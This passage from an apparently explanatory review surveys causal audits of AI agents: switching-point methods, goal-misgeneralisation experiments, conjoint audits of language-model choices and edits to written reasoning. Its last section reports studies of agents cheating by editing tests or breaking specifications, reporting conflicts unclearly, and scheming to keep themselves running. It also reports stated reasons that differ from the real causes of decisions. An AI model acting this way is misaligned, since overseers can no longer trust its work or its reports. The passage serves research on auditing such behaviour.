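The agent switches at 5/7, so the auditor can calculate that the share of working products in batch 1 is 0.5 / (5/7) = 0.7. In batch 2, only 10% work, so the agent starts by predicting a fault. The auditor therefore mixes repaired products into batch 2, and the agent switches at 5/9, which implies that 90% of the batch is faulty. Since the two batches have different fault rates, there is an arrow from batch to fault. The full procedure starts with the variables that directly affect the utility, then finds their parents, and so on.

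Richens and Everitt estimate the switching point by drawing q at random many times. In this example, the agent would predict a fault for about 71% of the draws. Binary search takes fewer queries if the agent's answers are consistent.

Imperfect agents make the estimate less precise. If the agent can have a regret of up to 0.05, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75. The auditor's estimate for batch 1 could then be anything from 67% to 74%, which is too wide a range to detect a difference of two or three points between batches.

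The method can recover relations among variables that nobody can observe. Richens and Everitt imagine two diseases that doctors can cure but not detect directly. A doctor decides whether to give patients a pain medication whose benefit depends on which diseases they have. An observer could work out whether either disease causes the other by curing one disease at a time and watching how the doctor's prescriptions change.

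#### A test on 1,000 simulated environments

Richens and Everitt tested a simplified version on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each environment had a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which influenced the other. To simulate imperfect agents, they calculated the expected utility of both options and chose at random whenever the worse one was within the allowed regret.

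The method found the right graph in about 90% of environments when the allowed regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift. Random guessing would be right half the time, because there were only two possible graphs. The error rate seemed to grow less than proportionally with the regret.

This experiment checks the mathematics more than it tests real agents. The simulated agents learned nothing, because the researchers calculated their decisions from the true model. Their mistakes were also random, whereas a trained network may make the same mistake every time. The simulation had only two variables, far fewer than most environments have.

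### Agents that change their environment

The original theorems exclude agents whose actions change the environment, which rules out most agents an auditor would want to study. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that the result also holds for such agents.

Their earlier paper presents LearnCID, an algorithm for this case. The paper's first example of such an agent is one that controls a sprinkler. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler make the grass wet. The agent is rewarded for wet grass but penalized for using water. Given this agent's policies under different shifts, the algorithm could learn how the month affects the chance of rain.

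However, for everything the decision directly affects, the user has to supply the other causes and the relevant probabilities. In the sprinkler example, the user has to know already how rain and the sprinkler affect the grass. The algorithm therefore can't show what the agent knows about the immediate effects of its own actions, which is often what an auditor most wants to know.

Ceriscioli and Mohan also extend the method to several agents. If one agent responds optimally to every shift while the others follow fixed policies, the experimenter can recover the whole model from that agent's choices and then calculate the best policies for the others.

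For tasks with many steps, the algorithm looks at two consecutive steps and treats the first action as part of the environment. This gives the rules for the whole task if they stay the same over time. If the rules change, the result can be misleading. In the paper's example of an agent that irrigates a farm, if the two steps are consecutive days in the rainy season, irrigation would seem to have no effect on soil moisture because the soil is already saturated.

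The computation required is again a serious limitation. In the worst case, the number of switching points to estimate grows roughly as n² × bⁿ for n variables with b values each. Ignoring constant factors, this is about 100,000 for ten yes-or-no variables and 400 million for 20. The algorithm also assumes optimal policies. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) lists scalable algorithms and the beliefs of suboptimal agents among the topics for further work.

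### Agents that make mistakes or miss changes

*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* objects that the theorems assume an agent is told directly about each shift, but a real agent has to detect shifts through its senses. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one. An agent that does well without being told would do equally well if it were told and ignored the information, so the theorems still apply to it.

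This reply works only for agents that adapt. If the product-testing agent has no way to find out that the mixture has changed, it will make the same prediction for every q. The auditor will then see no switching point and learn nothing about the batches.

Some agents can detect a shift from what they observe. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that tracks how likely each possible shift is, together with the likely state of the world. The paper shows that an established family of planning methods can still handle this calculation. Because the planner starts with a causal model, the paper shows how an agent could use such a model but doesn't establish that agents trained in other ways acquire one.

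An agent can also adapt by practising in the changed environment. If the product-testing agent receives feedback on thousands of predictions for each value of q, it will learn to switch near 5/7 even if it knew nothing about the batches beforehand. The switching point then shows how the environment works, but not what the agent knew before the shift. To find out what the agent knew, an auditor has to describe the change to it and record its first decision before it gets any feedback.

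Theorem 2 requires low regret after every shift, but real agents may do well after some shifts and badly after others. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still reveal part of the causal model, but their theorems don't cover this case.

For an audit, the agent's mistakes may be more interesting than the true model, because they could reveal false beliefs. But a false belief can look the same as a different goal. Suppose the product-testing agent switches at q = 0.625 instead of 0.71. It may believe that 80% of the products in batch 1 work, since 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. Or it may know the true figure is 70% but value correctly predicting a fault only 78% as much as correctly predicting that a product works, which would lead to the same switching point.

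The auditor can separate these two explanations with a mixture that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs about batches. If the auditor tells the agent that the product works with probability r, an agent that values both kinds of correct prediction equally will switch at r = 0.5, while the other will switch at about 0.44. This test assumes that the agent believes the stated probability and uses it correctly. Without some such assumption, the auditor can't tell from the agent's choices whether it has an unusual goal or a mistaken model of the world.

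## Audits of reinforcement-learning agents

The audits in this section date from 2019 to 2023 and cover agents that play video games or move around small grids. In nearly all of them, people guessed which variables mattered and then tested those guesses by intervening. None used a discovery algorithm to build the causal graph, although one program, Tosch's AutoExp, searched for relevant variables automatically.

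### Floor memory and the key-door room

The floor-memory experiment by Déletang and colleagues tests whether an agent remembers what it has seen. Like the grass-sand experiment, it takes place in a T-shaped maze. A grass tile at the start means the reward is at the left end, and a sand tile means it is at the right. The agent sees only the tiles next to it, so it can no longer see the cue when it has to turn.

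One agent had an internal memory, and the second nearly always turned correctly without one. The researchers suspected that the second agent used its position as a substitute for memory, moving to the left wall when it saw grass or the right wall when it saw sand, and then following that wall to the end. They tested this by pushing each agent to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor.

| Situation | Correct turns, agent with memory | Correct turns, agent without memory |
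|---|---|---|
| Grass, no push | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Sand, no push | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| Grass, pushed to the right wall | 99.6% | 10.7% |
| Sand, pushed to the left wall | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The researchers drew the causal graph themselves. In it, the floor affects the agent's position, which affects its final turn. They tested whether the floor also affects the turn by another route. It does for the agent with memory, which walks back to the correct side after being pushed away from it. The other agent has no memory of the cue, and at the right-hand wall it sees what it would see in an ordinary run with sand, so unfamiliar input doesn't explain its failures.

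In the key-door experiment, a reward lies behind a door that is open in some runs and closed in others, and the agent needs a key to open it. Agent A trained with both kinds of door, and agent B only with closed ones.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the key when the door is closed | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Takes the key when the door is open | 51.3% | 99.6% |
| Gets the reward, in runs where it chose to take the key | 97.4% | 99.3% |
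| Gets the reward, in runs where it chose to leave the key | 98.9% | 44.5% |
| Gets the reward when forced to take the key | 97.9% | 99.3% |
| Gets the reward when prevented from taking the key | 49.7% | 33.4% |

Preventing agent A from taking the key halves its success rate. The key looks useless in ordinary runs because the agent leaves it behind almost only when the door is open, and so does slightly better without it.

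Déletang and colleagues wanted to know whether the door affects the reward through the agent's decision about the key. They combined the two effects for agent A as follows:

deciding as if the door were closed: 0.998 × 0.979 + 0.002 × 0.497 = 0.978

deciding as if the door were open: 0.513 × 0.979 + 0.487 × 0.497 = 0.744

The difference is 0.234 for agent A and 0.001 for agent B, so only agent A uses this path. The 0.744 is for a hypothetical agent that treats the door as open when it may be closed, whereas the real agent A gets the reward in 99.5% of runs with an open door. An auditor who only wants the parents of the key decision needs just the first two rows of the table.

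### ReCCoVER

*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) automates more of the process. It looks for situations in which an agent relies on a correlation that could stop holding. Like the method of de Haan and colleagues, it uses a masked network that learns a separate policy for each subset of the features, but it trains the network by reinforcement learning instead of imitation.

The program first finds critical states, where the agent expects more future reward than in any state it could reach next. It then changes one feature of a critical state, keeping only changes that produce states the agent has rarely or never encountered. It runs the agent for a few steps from each altered state and compares the agent's reward with the masked policies' rewards. If the agent does much worse than a policy that ignores some feature, the program flags the state. If every policy fails, the change has probably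 made the task impossible.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested the program on two policies that they had deliberately trained to use the wrong feature:

- A taxi agent had to drop passengers at their destinations. It relied on a description of the passenger that usually predicted the destination. The program found 16 critical states and flagged four, one for each possible drop-off point.
- A driving agent followed the car in front and ignored the traffic light. The program found two critical states and flagged one, in which the light was red but the car in front drove on.

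The researchers then retrained both agents to use the features that the program's results suggested. When they ran the program again, it flagged nothing, but they checked the driving agent in only one critical state.

These results show that the program can detect a planted fault when the right alternative is on its list. The researchers chose that list by hand, with four of the 32 possible feature subsets for the taxi and three of 64 for the car. They also inspected the flagged states themselves to work out where the agent should use different features. Because the program tests for lost reward, it would miss a dependence that doesn't reduce the agent's reward within the few steps it runs (three for the taxi and one for the car).

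### Agents that pursued a place instead of a coin

Déletang and colleagues also trained an agent to collect a reward that was always in the southern quarter of a room. When they moved the reward, the agent still collected it 71% of the time when it was in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. These figures don't show whether the agent was lost or competently heading somewhere else.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that stay capable in a new situation but pursue a different goal from the one their training rewarded, which they call goal misgeneralisation. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the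 agent usually ignored it and went to the end of the level.

Moving the coin showed that the agent was not pursuing it, but "go right" and "go to the wall" both remained possible. The researchers therefore made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time, which supports "go right".

By contrast, the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. An auditor who used these estimates to infer what the agent's actions depend on would have wrongly picked the wall.

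The agent's success rate would also have been misleading. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin could be anywhere, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than seeking the coin.

More varied training largely removes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

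Langosco and colleagues separated other pairs of features in the same way. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it was mostly following colour. They trained another agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it only for opening chests. In mazes with more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

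In every case, the researchers thought of the alternative goal first and then built an environment to test it. They acknowledge that other goals might explain the same behaviour.

### Correlated distances in a maze

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top-right part of a maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, these agents sometimes go to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues tried to work out what determines the choice.

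They recorded 5,239 runs in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at some point, which they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The researchers proposed 11 measures, nearly all of them distances between the cheese, the corner and the decision square, and used logistic regression to see which predicted success. Six did individually, but they were strongly correlated. For example, a longer path from the cheese to the corner predicted less cheese-seeking on its own, but more cheese-seeking once the regression included the other measures.

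Three measures kept the same sign throughout: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the path length and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The last two had a correlation of 0.886. The table shows why the regression could not separate them.

| Measures in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict that the agent reaches the cheese) | 71.4% |
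| Cheese to corner | 77.3% |
| Cheese to corner, and path length to cheese | 81.7% |
| Cheese to corner, and straight-line distance to cheese | 81.9% |
| All three | 82.4% |

Adding either the number of steps to the cheese or the straight-line distance to it improves the prediction by more than four points, but then adding the other improves it by less than one. It matters which distance the agent uses, because an agent that aimed only to reach the cheese as soon as possible would use the number of steps and not the straight-line distance.

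The researchers edited mazes by hand to separate the two. When they lengthened the path to the cheese while leaving the straight-line distances unchanged, the agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese. The agent acts partly at random, so a longer path gives it more chances to go astray even if path length has no effect on its choice. This could have explained the regression result, but it doesn't explain the result of the edits, because there the researchers looked at the agent's first move from the decision square, not at whether it eventually reached the cheese.

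The evidence that straight-line distance affects the agent's choice is weaker. Mini and colleagues conclude that being visually close to the cheese makes the agent pursue it, even after controlling for path length. Peli Grietzer, who did the statistics, was more cautious in a longer account on the Alignment Forum. Mazes that vary only the straight-line distance were hard to make and gave mixed results. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping straight-line distance from the regression did not reduce its accuracy, which the paper does not mention. The paper's own results for 13 agents with different training regions also cast doubt on the effect. Path length had a negative coefficient for all 13, while straight-line distance had a zero coefficient for three and a positive one for a fourth. An auditor should therefore report path length as a cause of the agent's choice and straight-line distance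 as unresolved.

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an earlier account by the same group, listed four predictive measures. One had a puzzling positive coefficient, and the group later dropped it as a statistical artefact.

#### Intervening inside the network

Mini and colleagues also looked for the part of the network that represents the cheese. They picked out by eye 11 of the 128 channels in one layer whose activity seemed to follow the cheese's location, then replaced these channels' activity with activity recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, information about the cheese's location.

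Raising a single activation in one of these channels often drew the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the real cheese there had a stronger effect, so other parts of the network probably also track the cheese.

### Testing saliency maps

Researchers often use saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, to make claims about what a game-playing agent is attending to. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 such claims in 11 papers, and only three of those claims had further experimental support. They then tested three hypotheses of their own by changing objects in Toybox's editable versions of Atari games.

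One audit examined an agent playing Breakout, where players can score well by opening a tunnel through the bricks. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent aims at it. If so, the highlight should move with the tunnel. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the strength of the highlight varied greatly with the tunnel's position.

The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. Measurements from 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, although the maps had seemed to highlight enemies more when they were close. Moving the enemies also had almost no effect on their saliency.

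The saliency maps also highlighted the displayed score, which has no bearing on how to play well. The researchers froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes reduced the agent's rewards, typically because it died earlier, so its play depended on the score display. But the maps looked much the same under every change, and differences in saliency barely predicted how much reward the agent lost.

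Only this last test measured how well the agent played. The tunnel and enemy tests measured saliency, so they show that the maps are poor evidence for the claims, but not that the claims are false. An agent might avoid nearby enemies even if the maps don't highlight them. Testing whether it does would require moving an enemy and recording the agent's next action.

### An automated search

Tosch ran AutoExp on Breakout agents whose rules were known and on trained ones. AutoExp changes one attribute of the game at a time. In each search, it tried to find a change that would turn one outcome into another, such as aiming right into aiming left.

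One of the known agents tries to keep its paddle under the ball but sometimes moves at random. For one outcome, more than half of the searches returned an attribute of some brick, such as its width, which the agent never uses. This happened because the agent made a different random move after the change. Tosch therefore followed up only attributes that several searches had found. For aiming right, the only such attribute was the paddle's horizontal position, which four searches found. Tosch repeated each of these four trials with 100 random seeds. Changing the position raised the share of runs in which the agent aimed left from zero to 56%, 60% and 91% in three of the trials, but to only 6% in the other.

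Tosch then ran 300 searches on ten agents trained by reinforcement learning, but 195 of the searches reached the 12-hour limit without finishing. Fifteen searches found the paddle's horizontal position, three found the ball's position, and three found its velocity. Another 43 each found an attribute that no other search found, and all but one of these attributes belonged to a brick. Many of these findings were probably due to chance, given the results for the known agent.

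A shorter list of candidates made the search much faster. Tosch cut the list from more than 1,500 attributes to 14, one of which was the distance between ball and paddle. One search on the agent whose rule was known then took about five minutes and found that distance. But Tosch could choose a good list because Tosch already knew the agent's rule, and an auditor of a trained agent would have to guess which attributes to include.

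## Audits of language-model agents

Most audits of language-model agents use the conjoint design described earlier, with a model making the choices instead of people. The auditor randomises the attributes of the options and estimates each attribute's average effect from thousands of choices.

Randomising the variables is simpler than causal discovery, because it rules out hidden common causes and no algorithm has to search for a graph. But the auditor has to name the variables in advance, and the result covers only those. Most studies also fit a model without interactions, in which each attribute adds or subtracts a fixed amount regardless of the others. Such a model would describe the refund agent badly, because order value affects its decisions only when the customer reports a fault.

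### A hotel recommendation audit

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, asked 12 models to recommend one of five invented hotels. They randomised seven attributes and the order of the list, and collected 3,024 choices from each model. Choosing at random would give each hotel a 20% chance. The table shows the average effects of six attributes.

| Change | Effect on the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
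|---|---|
| Top guest rating instead of the lowest | +31.6 |
| Highest price instead of the lowest | −30.0 |
| Environmental certificate | +11.6 |
| More guest reviews | +8.3 |
| Part of a hotel chain | −1.8 |
| Management replies to reviews | +0.1 |

For the last row, the researchers used a threshold test like the one described earlier and confirmed that the average effect was smaller than 1.5 points in either direction.

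Being first on the list was worth about $12 a night, or about 3 points, since a hotel loses 30 points when its price rises by $120. This is an average, and models varied widely, with one favouring the first hotel about ten times as strongly. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* lists the absence of order effects as a standard assumption of the design, as well as the independence of each choice from the one before. Starting a new conversation for each choice satisfies the second assumption. Order effects are common in language models, so the auditor should randomise the order and treat position as another candidate variable.

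Researchers look for interactions by estimating an attribute's effect separately among options that share another attribute, a method that *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) describes. This takes more data than estimating average effects. Baig and colleagues calculated that their experiment could reliably detect average effects of 2 to 3 points, but could detect an interaction between rating and number of reviews only if it was at least 5.4 points. They chose in advance five interactions to test, which included two of the 21 possible pairs of the seven hotel attributes.

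### Comparing decisive attributes with stated ones

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tests whether a model can name the attribute that decided its choice. Each problem offers two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Each option is better than the other on at least one attribute, so every problem involves a trade-off. In one theme, the options are drugs rated on efficacy, safety, durability and patient adherence, and the model has to pick the one that best improves patients' outcomes over five years. The other themes are public policy and software.

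The study used 400 training problems and 100 test problems. The researchers showed the models each problem in four versions, varying the order of the attributes and of the options, and asked about each version three times. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in one setting with more reasoning and one with less, for eight settings in total. In every response, the model chose an option and named the most important attribute.

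For each theme and setting, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the training choices:

log-odds of choosing A = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄

Each d is the number of levels by which A beats B on one attribute, from −2 to 2, and each b is a fitted weight. Suppose the weights are 1.0 for efficacy and 0.6 for safety, b₀ is zero, and the drugs match on the other two attributes. If A is one level better on efficacy and two levels worse on safety, the log-odds of choosing A are 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the model chooses A with probability 0.45. The regression therefore predicts B, and safety is the decisive attribute because its term contributes most towards B.

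The regression predicted 80.4% of the choices on the test problems. A rule that gave all four attributes equal weight predicted 69.2%, and a rule that picked the option that was better on more attributes predicted 63.4%. But the model named the decisive attribute in only 61.0% of responses. The rate was almost the same, 61.3%, when the model was asked in a new conversation to score how decisive each attribute was.

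The highest match rate we could expect is about 80%, because the regression sometimes predicts the wrong option. Its decisive attribute then favours that option, while the model will normally name one that favours the option it chose. Few attributes favour any one option, so a model that named one at random from those favouring its choice would, by a rough calculation, still match about half the time. The models' rate of 61% is not much higher than that.

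Freedman and Toni also compared the named attribute with the one that best supported the model's actual choice. These attributes differed in 42.0% of responses when the top two attributes contributed almost equally, and in 11.0% when one contributed clearly more.

#### Removing and equalising attributes

The regression only estimates which attribute is decisive, so the researchers tested the estimate by intervention. In three combinations of theme and model, they removed one attribute from the description or set it to medium for both options. They then looked at 314 cases in which the named attribute differed from the decisive one.

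| Intervention | Choice changed, decisive attribute | Choice changed, named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the attribute | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Set it to medium for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

So in these cases, the regression was a better guide than the model's own account. Some of the changes in both columns are probably due to chance, because the models often gave different answers to different versions of the same problem.

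As a further check, the researchers replaced the drugs' durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. Models named it in no more than 0.3% of responses, and the regression identified it as decisive in no more than 1.6%. This shows that the method rarely mistakes an irrelevant attribute for the main one. The packaging may still have had an effect, since an attribute can influence many choices slightly without ever being the most important.

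A model that could give every combination of differences its own probability predicted 80.6% of choices, barely more than the regression. This is only limited evidence against interactions. There are 464 possible combinations with a trade-off but only 400 training problems, so the model had little data on most combinations and fell back on an additive estimate. It could easily have missed a strong interaction in a few combinations.

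### Shopping agents

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested agents that operate a shopping website. Each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and up to ten actions to put one of the products in the cart. They ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. In some trials, they added a nudge to one page, such as "This product is a best seller!". They repeated the experiment with pairs of products that had equal ratings, then edited the pages of those pairs to make the prices equal too and ran it again.

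The table shows the effects, in percentage points, for four of the models and for 30 people who made the same choices. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Nudge | Nudge, equal ratings and prices | Seen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8* | 24.5* | 75.5* | 13.4* | 53.3* | 16.7* |
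| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7* | 32.5* | 20.4 | 37.2* | 55.9* | −9.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7* | 30.2* | 93.2* | 1.4 | 9.7* | 5.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 88.8* |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | – | 9.9* | – | 4.0 |

GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always bought whichever product it saw first. In 12 of the 17 models, the effect of price was more than 15 points larger when the ratings were equal. An agent that picks the higher-rated product and uses price to break ties would show this pattern. For such an agent, the average effect of price depends mostly on how often ratings are tied in the experiment.

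The user's instructions also changed how much each factor influenced the agents' choices. The nudges had almost no effect when the prompt described the user as distrusting expert recommendations. When it described the user as valuing them highly, the agents nearly always followed the nudge and mostly disregarded price and rating.

The evidence is better for the effects of nudges and prices than for the effects of ratings. Cherep and colleagues controlled which product got the nudge and randomised the order of the products. Ratings and prices in the first experiment came from real products, so a higher-rated product may also have had a better description. Editing the prices to be equal removed the effect of price, which confirms that agents were responding to the price on the page. The researchers didn't edit the ratings in the same way.

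### Immigration decisions

In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between two applicants for admission to the United States, each described by nine attributes, in 10,000 random scenarios. Both models are now far behind the best ones. Mao and Zhao compared the results with those of an earlier experiment on people. The table converts their estimates into the share of choices the first applicant would get if the two were otherwise identical.

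| First applicant against second | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a contract with a US employer / will look for work on arrival | 65% | 91% | 99% |
| Woman / man | 53% | 58% | 63% |
| From Iraq / from India | 35% | 48% | 59% |

The models usually prefer the same things people do, but more strongly. Mao and Zhao report that a contract gives a "97.5% higher probability" of acceptance by GPT-4, which is the gap between 98.8% and 1.2%. The gap would be smaller for applicants who differed in other ways, because one of them might already be the clear favourite.

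In interviews, the models said that gender should not influence such decisions, but it influenced theirs. GPT-4 said that applicants from Iraq might need additional security checks, yet in the experiment it preferred them to otherwise identical applicants from India. These statements were about what should matter in general, so they are weaker evidence about self-knowledge than Freedman and Toni's comparison, in which models explained particular choices.

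Mao and Zhao acknowledge that they mainly examined the effect of each factor separately, although the interviews suggested that factors interact. According to one GPT-3.5 response, for example, many earlier visits to the United States could cast doubt on an applicant's claim of fleeing persecution, because the applicant could have sought asylum sooner. An analyst could use the same 10,000 choices to test whether earlier visits count more against applicants who make this claim than against others.

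### Do stated reasons match the causes?

The hotel audit also compared the reasons models gave with the causes of their choices. The ranking of attributes by how often a model mentioned them correlated with their ranking by actual effect at between 0.59 and 0.85. But the models almost never mentioned list position, which affected their choices, and they mentioned hotel chains more often than their small effect would justify.

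*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) found mismatches in both directions. GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to decide whether to look at safety evidence before launching a product. The 900 scenarios covered every combination of five fields of work, three probabilities of a problem, four levels of severity, five costs of looking and three ways of presenting the evidence.

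The severity of the possible problem strongly affected whether the models inspected the evidence. For example, o3 inspected it in 15% of runs when the problem was negligible and 89% when it was severe. Raising the probability of a problem from 10% to 70% changed the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points in any model, although the models weighed expected costs and benefits in nearly all their explanations. The severity result is hard to interpret precisely because the most severe problem, bias against a protected group, differed from the others in kind as well as degree.

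Tafveez then changed one feature at a time in cases where a model had skipped the inspection. When the evidence was presented as a report to look for instead of as scattered records, 48% to 80% of the decisions reversed, but only 20% to 68% of the new explanations mentioned it. When the probability was raised, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in at least 92% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. These percentages aren't average effects because the cases were selected, and some decisions may have reversed by chance, as with the resubmitted refund requests.

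A model's stated reasons can suggest variables to test, but they can't replace an experiment, and an auditor also needs to test variables that the model doesn't mention. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search for these unmentioned variables. A language model proposes concepts that might affect a decision, a program edits the inputs to vary each one, and statistical tests identify those that change decisions without appearing in the audited model's reasoning. Across three decision tasks and seven models, this method found the effects of gender and race that earlier researchers had found by hand, as well as effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing. It can miss any influence that the proposing model doesn't propose.

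### Editing an agent's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) treats each step of this reasoning as a variable and intervenes on it. Its program records the original reasoning and answer, then replaces the first step with one that contradicts it. The model being tested, GPT-4o, writes the remaining steps again and gives a new answer. A second model judges how similar the two answers are.

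The answer stayed essentially the same for 96% of science questions, 92% of general knowledge questions and 20% of mathematics questions. Khanzadeh gives an overall rate of 77% from 30 audited cases. The three percentages can't all come from those 30 cases, because the first two alone would need at least 35, so the figures are only a rough guide. All the tasks were questions with written answers, so the study doesn't show how such edits affect an agent's actions in an environment.

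Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning was often a performance that played no role in producing the answer, but the experiment doesn't establish this. In one case, the edited step denied that humans cause climate change, and the final answer barely changed. Khanzadeh observes that the model often corrects such a contradiction in a later step and returns to its original position. When that happens, the later reasoning helps produce the answer. Because the model rewrites the steps after the edit, the test measures the edit's total effect, including any later correction that cancels it.

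The same problem would arise with the refund agent if it wrote "the customer reports a fault" before approving a request. If we changed this sentence to "the customer reports no fault" and the agent still approved the request, it might have ignored the sentence, or reread the customer's message and corrected the mistake. Either way, its decision could depend entirely on the fault report in the message.

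If the agent refused instead, we would know that the text can affect its decision. This dependence is real, since the agent takes its own earlier text as input. But the edit pairs the message with reasoning that may never accompany it in normal use, so we would learn little about how often the written reasoning determines the decision in normal use. We also wouldn't learn which features of the request led the agent to write the sentence.

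Editing the reasoning therefore tests how a policy responds to altered text. To find what its decisions depend on in the situation, the auditor has to edit the customer's message. To learn whether the message affects the decision through the written reasoning, the auditor can edit the message and hold the reasoning fixed, or swap in reasoning the model wrote for a similar request. It also helps to count separately the runs in which the model corrects the edit.

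### What leads agents to cheat or cause harm

Several 2026 studies vary features of a task to find out when agents misbehave. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models 20 short programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. An agent could pass every test only by breaking the specification or editing the tests, both of which counted as cheating. Ozer and Nti used three levels of pressure (none, criticism for repeated failure, and a threat of shutdown), each with and without a note that a human auditor would review every change. Five models did each task once under each of the six conditions, for 600 runs.

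Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Pressure seemed to increase cheating and the auditor's note seemed to reduce it, but neither effect was statistically significant after the preregistered correction for multiple tests.

Those tests averaged over effects that seem to differ between types of pressure and between models. In a later analysis, criticism for repeated failure raised cheating among the three models from 68% to 86%, while the threat of shutdown left it almost unchanged at 67%. The auditor's note reduced GPT-5.6's rate from 97% to 75% and hardly changed the rates of the other two. Kimi K3, which the researchers added afterwards, cheated in 57 of 60 runs without the note and 26 of 60 with it. The researchers looked for these patterns after seeing the data, so the patterns need to be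 tested in another experiment. The note may also have reduced cheating by making the exchange look like a test.

Ozer and Nti originally instructed the agent to follow the specification, but also told it that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They later added that the specification takes priority and that the agent should leave a contradictory test failing and report it. This addition had the largest effect of any factor, eliminating cheating in all 280 runs with seven models. It combines several instructions, so we can't tell which one mattered. In 97% of the original cheating runs, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning, so the cheating wasn't simply a misunderstanding. Only 30% of the final reports explained the conflict clearly.

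Answers to hypothetical questions poorly predicted this behaviour. GPT-5.6 never chose the shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, but it cheated in 103 of its 120 runs.

Models also seem to cheat more on harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) made three puzzle games harder in five stages and found that most models cheated more as the difficulty rose. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that difficulty triggers attempts to cheat on larger programming tasks, and that nearly every model it tested tried to cheat. But a harder task also brings more failures and often a longer run, so these results don't show which of those changes leads to cheating.

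*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used 400 office and software scenarios to examine when agents scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue their own aims. Giving the agent a long-term goal, such as keeping itself in operation, had by far the largest effect, and pressure added little. However, the researchers kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed, and they tested only seven of the possible combinations of their four factors. Their validation figures also imply that the automatic judge labelled every run in the validation sample as scheming, so the figures don't show that it can recognise an innocent run. The ranking of the factors is more credible than any of the scheming rates.

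Another weakness of changing one factor at a time is that the resulting ranking of causes may hold only near the starting scenario. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) started from a high-pressure scenario in which an agent misbehaved in 79.7% of runs. Making the agent's goal implicit lowered this rate by 18 points, and giving the agent a utilitarian ethical framework lowered it by 23. These effects changed when the researchers repeated the analysis from a different scenario.

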